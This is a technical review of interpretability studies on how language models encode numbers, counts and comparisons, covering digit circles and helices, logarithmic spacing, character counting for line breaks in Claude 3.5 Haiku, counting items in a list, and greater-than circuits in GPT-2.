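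h ≈ C · (a, cos 2πa/T₁, sin 2πa/T₁, …, cos 2πa/T₄, sin 2πa/T₄)

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted to the data, sets the direction and size of each of the nine terms. With one circle, this formula describes an ordinary helix, like a spring, because the number moves along the line as it goes round.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the original number. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. They compared this effect with the effects of using the real activation, the circles alone, and the nine directions along which the activations varied most.

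| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the real activation's effect, and the circles alone reproduced 82%, so the line added little. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula probably doesn't work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix reproduced only 66% of the effect, and the nine main directions did better. The activations therefore contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out, and some tasks depend on that information.

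Circles make addition simple, because adding numbers means adding angles. For 27 + 15 on the circle with T = 10, 252° plus 180° is 432°, which is the same as 72° and gives a final digit of 2. On the circle with T = 100, 97.2° plus 54° is 151.2°, which gives 42. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. In coordinates, it requires products:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A weighted sum can't produce these products, just as it can't combine a match between city and country with "not". In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the feed-forward layers compute the products, so the central step is still a hypothesis. The helix for the sum explained less in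 Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Llama3.1-8B probably uses other methods as well.

They also tested how accurately a model could add numbers by adding their positions along a line. The best line through GPT-J's number representations had an R² of 0.997, but adding positions on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100. This is about what one would expect. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and adding two positions raises it to about 2.2. The error must be below 0.5 for the sum to round to the right answer.

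GPT-J's mistakes also fit a circular code. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% exactly 10 too high. The model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly. Failure to carry a digit doesn't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, since they were no more common in sums that required a carry.

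### Neurons that read the circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied this encoding in single neurons. In GPT-J, they estimated each feed-forward neuron's effect on the answer, kept the 4,587 most influential (about 1% of the total) and set the others to their averages. The model still solved 80% of the addition problems. They found that each neuron's input before the nonlinearity, r_j · x + b_j, rises and falls as a, b or a + b increases, most often with periods close to 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced these inputs with values from fitted cosine curves, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

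Suppose a neuron's input is 3 cos(2π(a + b − 2)/10) − 1 (invented figures), where a + b is the sum being computed. This is positive only when the sum ends in 1, 2 or 3, so the neuron responds the same way to 12, 42 and 172. It is a numerical neuron, but it doesn't represent the value 42. The model can still arrive at 42 if neurons with other periods promote different sets of answers and only 42 belongs to all of them. Neurons that write directly to the output often promote answers at regular intervals, with the same period as their input.

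These are the best candidates for numerical neurons in the studies of written values discussed here. But the evidence comes from one model doing addition, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did not check what the neurons respond to in other text. They also note that earlier research on Llama3-8B found important neurons with different activation patterns.

### Logarithmic spacing

People tend to judge quantities by ratio, so the difference between 10 and 20 feels larger than that between 110 and 120. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar compression of the spacing between larger numbers in six models. Each prompt listed three numbers, each followed by an equals sign and the same number, then a fourth number and an equals sign. The researchers read the activation at the final equals sign, just before the model repeated the fourth number.

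Researchers reduced the activations to one dimension and averaged the positions of numbers close to each power of ten. They then fitted the lengths of the steps between successive averages to αβⁱ, where i is the step number and β is the ratio of each step to the previous one. β is 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the steps are equal. A value below 1 means the scale is compressed more strongly than a logarithmic one.

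The researchers chose the dimension with PCA and with PLS. PCA finds the direction along which activations vary most, without using the numbers' values, while PLS finds the direction along which activations covary most with those values.

| Model | Order preserved, PCA (1 = perfectly) | β, PCA | β, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
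| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the spacing of numbers in all six models was far closer to logarithmic than linear, although the direction found in Llama-3.1-8B barely put the numbers in order. Mistral-7B's spacing was almost exactly logarithmic with PCA but roughly linear with PLS, with a large margin of error. AlQuabeh and colleagues think PLS distorts the natural spacing because it is fitted to the numbers' values. The activations may instead contain several directions related to size, with each method finding a different one.

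A simpler possible explanation for the PCA result is that the direction tracks only the number of digits. Each power of ten has one more digit than the last, so such a direction would also have a β of 1. To check this, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random strings of letters of matching lengths. One dimension explained less of the variation for letters (16% to 24%) than for numbers (31% to 60%). But in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B it still ordered the strings well (rank correlation 0.89), so length may account for part of the effect.

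*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, separates a number's size from its length in digits more directly. Cacioli measured the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In all 16 later layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms predicted these distances better than differences between their values. The logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%.

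Cacioli suggests that the compression comes from the training data, because small numbers are much more common in text. According to a curve fitted to a sample of web pages, 10 appears about six times as often as 100. But a model with a logarithmic arrangement did not necessarily use it. Only Llama's comparisons depended on the ratio between quantities the way people's do. In early layers, shifting the activations along a direction for size affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as shifting them along random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it affected them only 1.2 times as much.

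### Numbers as strings

The text "911" can be a quantity or just a string of characters, as in a phone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a distance based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200, for example, is 1.

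On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. The models responded only partly to context. Edit distance's share rose to 31% when the numbers in the prompt were written as str(100), which marks text in programming languages, and fell to 16% when they were written as int(100), which marks an integer.

This blend can lead to wrong decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that a compound was needed at 785 parts per million and asked them to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such cases with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.02% and 0.41%.

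Digit circles could explain these errors, although Marjieh and colleagues did not test this. With one circle per digit and equal weight for each, 785 and 685 are one step apart on the hundreds circle, a distance of 0.62. But 785 and 791 are one step apart on the tens circle and four on the units circle, a combined distance of 2. A model that compared numbers this way would choose 685 as closer to 785. Edit distance and digit circles make different predictions for 385, which has the same edit distance from 785 as 685 does but is four steps away on the hundreds circle.

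Marjieh and colleagues also trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict both distances. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values for logarithmic distance and 0.65 for edit distance. Both probes take their input from the last token before the rating, so they may partly detect the rating the model is about to give.

### Detecting arithmetic errors

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether a wrong answer can be detected from activations before the model writes it. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers and read the residual stream at the equals sign. This model writes one digit at a time, so they trained probes to predict the hundreds digit of the answer. Half of the 800 sums were ones where the model got that digit wrong.

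A circular probe was about 92% accurate in the last few layers at predicting the digit the model was about to write. A linear classifier with a separate direction for each digit did equally well, while a probe that fitted the digits to a single line did badly in every layer. Both results are what one would expect if the digits lie on a circle, because each digit is then the furthest point in its own direction, but no single line puts all ten in order.

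Probes trained to predict the correct digit were more than 90% accurate, even though the model's own digit was wrong half of the time. The probes probably did not do the addition themselves, because the correct digit became readable only long after layer 5, where other probes could already read the digits of both numbers. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model has partial, noisy information about the right answer and that the probes filter out the noise.

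Detectors that used both kinds of information recognised errors with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained only on plain sums were still about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems. But when Sun and colleagues told the model that a step looked wrong and asked it to try again, it corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 errors the detector had found.

### How far the accounts conflict

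The linear and logarithmic accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Cacioli presents Zhu and colleagues' result as evidence for a linear scale, but Zhu and colleagues' probe predicted log₂ of the number, so the result fits a logarithmic scale just as well. A logarithmic curve is also nearly straight over a short range, as Cacioli points out, so probes for plain values can work there. A model can also have both scales. If one direction follows n and another follows log n, a probe will find whichever it was trained to predict. The accounts still disagree about which scale dominates the distances between the representations of numbers, and the answer may depend on the range. In GPT-J, position along the main direction of variation is close to linear in the number from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100.

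Logarithmic spacing does not rule out circles either. Cacioli tested 17 numbers from 10 upwards, and all of them except the number 15 end in zero. A circle for the units digit would put nearly all of them at the same point, so the experiment could hardly have detected one. Models may also use size and digits for different purposes. The best causal evidence favours circles, while the direction Zhu and colleagues found changes the size of an answer without determining its digits.

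The digit circles and the helix are harder to tell apart. The numbers from 20 to 29 share a point at 72 degrees on a tens-digit circle, but are spread from 72 to 104.4 degrees on the helix's circle with T = 100. A probe that turns the T = 100 circle back by 16.2 degrees would place every number within 16.2 degrees of its tens digit's point. Those points are 36 degrees apart, so the probe would always get the digit right. Levy and Geva's tens-digit probe could therefore succeed on a helix. Their flip would not distinguish the two either, because half a turn adds 50 on both circles.

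Testing whether 20 and 29 coincide would distinguish the two codes. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the T = 100 circle without any numbers ending in 3, then placed those numbers on it. Each landed roughly where its full value predicts. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. This favours a continuous circle in GPT-J, but Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, where Levy and Geva found their digit circles, would need the same test.

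## How models keep a count

No token in "apple, apple, apple" means three, so the model has to work out the count from several positions. It need not represent that count with the codes it uses for written numerals such as "3". A longer list usually also has more words, more characters and a later last position, so a unit that seems to respond to the number of items may be responding to any of these instead.

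### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of counting. It investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, breaks lines. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model continuing such a text has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit.

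In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line should break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits. The model receives only token identities, not character counts or a visible margin. Haiku still predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line when tested on prose wrapped at 28 widths between 15 and 150 characters.

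Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count of characters since the last newline, from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. Plotted along the first three, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because the count alone fixes a position on it, but it needs six dimensions to bend in. After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can do this without the count lying along a straight line, just as the height of a point on a spring is enough to tell how far along the spring it is.

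Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features that follow the count. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers at once. Each feature is active over a range of counts and strongest near the middle, a pattern called a tuning curve. One responds between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strength shows where the count lies between their peaks. Together the ten features closely reproduce the whole curve that represents the count. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features represent small counts more precisely than large ones. The researchers compare the features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. But the features are directions in the residual stream, and the study does not show that any feed-forward neuron has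 such a tuning curve.

### Why the count follows a curve

One reason for the curve is that it keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length. If counts lay along a straight line with a distance δ between neighbours, 150 would be 149δ away from 1, and the vectors for large counts would have to be very long. The model rescales its vectors before each layer, which removes most differences in length. Giving each count its own dimension would solve this but take 150 dimensions, whereas the curve uses six.

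Haiku packs so many counts into six dimensions that the similarity between two counts' vectors falls below zero as the counts move apart, then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples in a simulation without language. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. Any system that packs an ordered series this tightly should have the ripples, so they are weak evidence of anything specific to Haiku.

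The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head scores an earlier position with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the score would be their product, and a high score would not mean that the margin was near. A count of 42 would score 2,100 against a width of 50, with 8 characters left, but 4,200 against a width of 100, with 58 left.

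If the count and the width are represented on a circle, a head can detect when a particular number of characters remain. Suppose each character is a step of 2 degrees (an invented figure), so that a count of 42 lies at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that turns the count forward by 16 degrees lines the two up, and the score reaches its maximum of 1. With the same count and a width of 100, which lies at 200 degrees, the score is −0.17. This head responds most when 8 characters remain, whatever the width.

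### How attention heads build and compare the counts

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that work this way, which they named boundary heads. The model stores the width of each finished line at the newline that ends it. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and for a width of the same value have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the head's matrices transform both, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the last newline when the line is almost full. A head chosen at random from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

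The model uses several boundary heads in the same layer, because a single head's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Each head rotates the representation of the count by a different amount, and their summed output separates all the distances that matter. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that do not, and it did so on real text with an AUC of 0.91.

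Attention heads also produce the count. For the first few tokens of a line, a head in the first layer attends only to the last newline. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the amount the newline still gets indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this to characters at about four per token and adjusts if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Five such heads gave an estimate with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers raised it to 0.97.

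In Haiku, the attention heads affected the character count about four times as much as the feed-forward layers did, so Gurnee and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of their analysis. Searching only the feed-forward neurons for a character counter would therefore miss most of the mechanism.

### What the interventions showed

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the curve by removing the directions that contain it from one early layer. This made predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed them elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the aluminum prompt, they then replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is strong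 evidence that the model uses the count, although the replacement experiment used only one prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" as well as to newlines, because in listings of changes to code it marks a place where a new count might start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the newline properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried lowered the newline's probability, originally 0.79, only moderately. The few that lowered it a lot mostly came from code, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more.

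### The same task in open models

Only Anthropic can inspect Haiku's activations, so a test in other models is valuable. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether open models predicted a newline at the end of each line. They then fitted linear probes to predict the number of characters since the last newline.

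| Model | Newlines predicted (%) | Best layer for the probe | R² | Variation in the top three directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9 | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1 | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8 | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7 (four sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8 |

Model size does not explain which models can do the task. The largest GPT-2 reached 19.7%, while the much smaller Pythia-410m reached 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the GPT-2 models were trained on less text with fixed line widths. The probe works slightly better in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, although the smaller model predicts far fewer newlines.

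The stronger models have a smooth curve like Haiku's, and sparse autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B contain features whose activation rises to a peak at a particular character count and then falls. One Llama feature peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma feature near 69, and the peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole line. But the curve mostly fits in three dimensions, while Haiku's needs six, and the count is easiest to read in a later layer, never in either of the first two. The count is also less precise than Haiku's. If counts are spread evenly up to 150, an R² of 0.868 means a typical error of about 16 characters, compared with about 5 for probes in Haiku.

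Part of the difference may arise because Sinii and Balagansky used only one line width. The characters so far and the characters left always add up to 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Haiku computes the count first and then the number left. If open models do the same, the best layer for the probe could be the one where they represent the distance to the margin. The replication included no interventions and did not look for boundary heads. It shows that several model families share the behaviour and a similar geometry, but not whether they share the algorithm.

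### Counting items in a list

Counting the items in a short list has to be exact, but in a count of characters, which grows by several per token, an error of a few may not matter. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, gave models lists of one to nine fruits, such as "apple, apple, apple", and asked how many there were. Their main experiments on text used Qwen2.5-7B, and they ran further tests on a Llama 3 model of similar size.

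To read the count at a given item, Hasani and colleagues copied the item's activations into a short prompt that contains one placeholder item and a question about how many items there are. If the model answers "4", the activations carried a count of four. In lists that repeated one fruit, the model gave the item's correct position with a probability of almost 1 for each of the first five items and 0.84 for the ninth. In lists of different fruits, the probability was 1 for the first three items but only 0.26 for the sixth and 0.12 for the ninth. Hasani and colleagues call this pattern "slightly weaker", which understates the drop.

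Yet Qwen2.5 gave the correct total for every list of different fruits. It keeps the count in the commas. From the second comma on, each one encodes the position in the list of the item that follows it. When the activations of the last comma in a list of nine different fruits were copied into the same short prompt, the model answered "9" with a probability of 0.90. When Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's activations with those of the first, performance fell by 0.75 for repeated fruits and by 0.97 for different ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

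Changing the punctuation also caused errors, but it affected the two models differently. With the question after the list, Qwen2.5 was right on 92% of lists that repeated one fruit, 97% of lists without commas, and 8% of lists in which some commas appeared twice. The corresponding figures for Llama 3, from the paper's supplement, are 94%, 19% and 56%. Both models can count list items, but they seem to depend on different cues.

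Another experiment tested whether the model adds up all the items at the end or updates a count as it goes. Hasani and colleagues copied the last two items of one list over the first two of another. If the first list has six items and the second has four, a running counter should continue from six and reach eight after the two remaining items. When the question came before the list, Qwen2.5 gave the predicted answer a probability of 0.82, and Llama 3 gave it 0.70. When only one item was copied, the probabilities were 0.00 and 0.03. The paper's effect score for one item in Qwen2.5 is still 0.23, but only because the original answer became less likely. When the question came after the list, the probability of the predicted answer never exceeded 0.40. The running counter is therefore well supported only when the question comes before the list.

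The count also depends on the type of item. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple encodes a count of four, rather than the total of six apples or nine fruits. If a single piece of another fruit interrupts the apples, the count continues. This fits Llama 3's difficulty with totals. On mixed lists with repeats, it counted one kind of fruit correctly at least 90% of the time, but the total at most 6% of the time. Qwen2.5 did much better on totals, so keeping a separate count for each fruit does not prevent a model from adding the counts.

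The counts one to nine became readable in order, from about layer 5 to layer 16 of 28, with larger counts appearing in deeper layers. Hasani and colleagues conclude that a model's depth limits how far it can count. That may hold for item counters that update one step at a time, but Haiku counts up to 150 characters in two layers. Its heads estimate the length of a line from many tokens at once, which is fast but imprecise.

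### Whether single neurons respond to quantity

All of these results concern whole activation vectors or directions, but Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) looked at single units in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to write "apple" between 10 and 100 times and recorded the 8,192 values of the last layer's hidden state at each step. They call these values neurons, but the values are coordinates of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons.

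Hou and colleagues let the model number the words as it wrote them in one condition, and had it count "mentally", without writing any numbers or marks, in another. They correlated each unit's activation with the step number over the first 100 steps. The average correlation was 0.523 for the 500 units that rose most and −0.527 for the 500 that fell most. These trends were clear when the model counted mentally and much weaker when it wrote the numbers down, probably because it could then continue from the last number.

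The experiment cannot show that the units respond to quantity. At step 40, the model has written 40 apples, but it has also written 40 words, and a unit that slowly drifts as any text gets longer would have the same correlation. The main trends in the hidden state were also very similar when the instructions forbade counting, as one would expect from a signal for position. The signal did not make the model accurate either. Across all the study's tasks, Llama's average error was 103% of the target number when it counted mentally and 21% when it counted explicitly.

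The method could also miss number neurons. A neuron that responds most at 50 apples and less on either side, as Haiku's features do for character counts, would have almost no correlation with the step number. Hou and colleagues selected units whose activation rises or falls steadily, and this kind of analysis cannot measure how common peaked responses are.

Neurons that respond only to position do exist. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the feed-forward layers of OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's nonlinearity outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, so a neuron is either active or not. For each neuron, they measured how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron is active:

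I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

Here T is the length of the texts (2,048 tokens), fₚ is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is its average over all positions. A neuron that is active 30% of the time at every position scores 0. One that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second has f = 0.5 and scores log 2, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues classified neurons scoring above 0.05 as positional and compared their patterns on encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. Some were active only within fixed ranges of positions, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered every position. Larger models relied less on these neurons.

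The earlier study of GPT-2 neurons also found some whose activation depends on token position, and a few of these recur across training runs. In the apple task, a neuron active only between the 40th and 60th tokens would appear to respond most to about 50 apples, even though it would also be active at those positions in a text that never mentions apples.

None of these studies identifies a neuron that responds to quantity independently of length and position. The best evidence that models represent quantity separately comes from the lists of grouped fruits, where the third orange is the fifth item but carries a count of three. To look for such a neuron, researchers could compare a list of ten two-word items with a list of twenty one-word items. Both lists have twenty words, so a position neuron should respond the same way at the end of each, while a number neuron should respond differently.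 Researchers would also have to vary the number of commas, since the commas can carry the count.

### A finite stock of counting states

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, argue that models count with a limited number of internal states, like fingers, rather than by a general rule of adding one, and fail when the states run out. Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants, without tools, to count repeated letters in lists of increasing length. A model passed a length if its average error over 16 lists was below 5% of that length.

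Every model's answers stayed close to the true count up to a limit, which was far below the amount of text the model can accept. Beyond that limit, the answers often jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away. Dai and Fan argue that this sudden collapse suggests a finite set of states, because a model that estimated quantity on a continuous scale would make gradually larger errors. Changing the letter or the separator also moved the limit in several models, which fits the dependence on commas in the fruit lists and is evidence against a fully abstract counter.

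But counting could also collapse suddenly without discrete states. If the representations of neighbouring counts get closer together, the model may become unable to distinguish them and instead output numbers that are common in text. Other studies found that errors grew more gradually. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that models that process images count small groups precisely but give noisy estimates of larger ones. In the Padua study, errors also grew with the target number, though GPT-4.1 generally stayed close to the target.

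One of Dai and Fan's own results doesn't fit the comparison with fingers well. When GPT-5.4-mini counted one letter while doing another task, reasoning and coding questions disrupted the count more than keeping a second count did. If counting used up a stock of states reserved for it, a second count should have been the most disruptive. Dai and Fan conclude that the resource is general, which suggests that the limit comes more from interference between tasks than from a limited supply of count states.

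Dai and Fan looked for the states inside Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items. A direction fitted to the activations on successful trials tracked the count closely up to that point, but not beyond it. They take this to mean that the model has lost the count. The representation may instead bend. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of Haiku's curve would also stop tracking the count further along, even though Haiku would still represent it.

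Their patching experiment supports the idea that the model represents counts along a smooth path more than the idea that it uses separate states. They took activations from lists of 1 to 26 items and inserted them into a list of ten, blending the activations of neighbouring items to make the lengths match. The answer still moved towards the count of the source list, most strongly when they replaced the items' activations around layer 31 of 62. Blending should disrupt the count more if each item has a distinct state that the model must recognise exactly.

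Dai and Fan also tried to correct 40 failed counts by moving the activation at the last token to where the fitted line predicted the correct count should be. This did not work reliably, and they plausibly infer that the count involves more than one direction. But the failure does not show that the model has run out of states. If the true path is curved, the edit moved the activation to the wrong place. The information may also be present in one part of a system but not be used in the answer. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* studied models that count stones on Go boards and found that linear probes could still read the quantity from the image-processing part well beyond the training range. Fitting a curved path to Gemma's activations on lists of more than 26 items would show whether the same is true of text.

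## From two numbers to a yes or no answer

A model that answers "Is 1923 > 1987?" turns two quantities into a Boolean. This can be simpler than handling "not", where the truth value is the product of two signals, because the difference a − b is a weighted sum and its sign shows which number is larger. But this works only if the model represents size along a line. It doesn't work if the model represents the last digit on a circle, because 9 is then next to 0.

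### Later years in GPT-2 Small

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. To score the model, they added the probabilities of the later years and subtracted those of the start year and earlier years. Over 10,000 sentences, the difference averaged 81.7 percentage points.

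They used path patching to find the components responsible. This form of activation patching changes what one component passes to another but leaves its other connections unchanged. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01, which causes errors.

Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last token to the start year and copy it forward. When Hanna and colleagues multiplied these heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, the start year scored highest, so the heads carry the year without comparing it to others. The feed-forward layers do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the start year and lower the rest, while layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years. Layer 8 affects the output mainly by influencing later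 layers.

Hanna and colleagues tested these connections by supplying the real start year only through them and using 01 everywhere else. The model still scored 72.7 points. When they did the reverse, the score fell to −36.6, meaning the model gave most of the probability to impossible years.

They then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 separately. Most had almost no effect, and none of the important ones computed "greater than" alone. A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, so the start year changes how strongly it promotes years, but not which years it promotes. The correct cutoff has to move with the start year, and two neurons together can move it. In an invented example, neuron P lowers the score of 20 by 1 and raises those of 40 and 60 by 1, while neuron Q lowers the scores of 20 and 40 by 2 and raises that of 60 by 2. P is active for start years of 30 or later,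 and Q for start years of 50 or later.

| Start year | Active neurons | Effect on 20 | Effect on 40 | Effect on 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | P | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 50 | P and Q | −3 | −1 | +3 |

The sum has the right cutoff in both rows, although each neuron's own cutoff is fixed. In GPT-2, the ten most important neurons in layer 10 added up to a rough version of "greater than", and including more neurons made the cutoff sharper.

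It is less clear which number code these neurons use. The activations entering the feed-forward layers were ordered by start year, but removing the directions that showed this order made little difference. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7.

The circuit is also narrower than its name suggests. It works for sentences about price ranges as well as years, but GPT-2 also uses it for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and wrongly predicts later years. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 uses other components and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers. Researchers still use the circuit as a reference, for example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

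### The same task with a transcoder

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisited the year task with a different method. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the model's feed-forward layers. Each feature is computed from the input to one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers identified influential features for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then varied the start year and measured which end years each feature promoted.

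Several features promoted large numbers, mostly in later layers, which agrees with the original study. But the cutoff often didn't change with the start year. The feature that contributed most to the answer 18 promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 1790. Another feature contributed only when the start year was 11, and a third only for start years from 6 to 14. These look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. Choosing features on a single prompt probably exaggerates this, since any feature specific to 11 has a good chance of appearing in a list made from a prompt with 1711.

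Some features had no obvious connection with size. One promoted even numbers after odd start years. In ordinary text it was most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general. Alternatively, it could respond to two unrelated things.

The replication supports the role of the later feed-forward layers but doesn't confirm the details of the mechanism. The features belong to the transcoder, not to GPT-2, and Goodfire selected the clearest ones by hand. Some features also promoted years that didn't match the texts that activated them.

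### Asking the question directly

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used prompts that call for a Boolean answer, such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They counted an answer as correct if the right word, "Yes" or "No", scored higher than the other. All six models they chose were at least 98% accurate on 1,000 random prompts.

They made pairs of prompts by swapping the two numbers, which reverses the answer. They then copied activations from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt and measured how far the scores moved, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch). In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the activations for the first digit of either number had a measurable effect. Any sensible method of comparison would produce this result, since the first digits alone settle about 89% of comparisons between random four-digit numbers.

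At the last position, copying the output of attention head 24.5 (layer 24, head 5) had an effect of 0.37, and copying that of head 24.7 had an effect of 0.20. The next largest effect was 0.07. The same two heads also had the largest effects with two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

Bhardia and colleagues plotted each head's output along the two directions in which it varied most. "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups along the first direction. The prompts did not separate in the residual stream entering layer 24, but they did in the stream entering layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the two heads create the "greater than" signal rather than pass on an existing one.

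The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a property can be easy to read from activations while accounting for little of their variation, as with the truth directions in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Training a linear probe at each layer would better test when the comparison first becomes readable.

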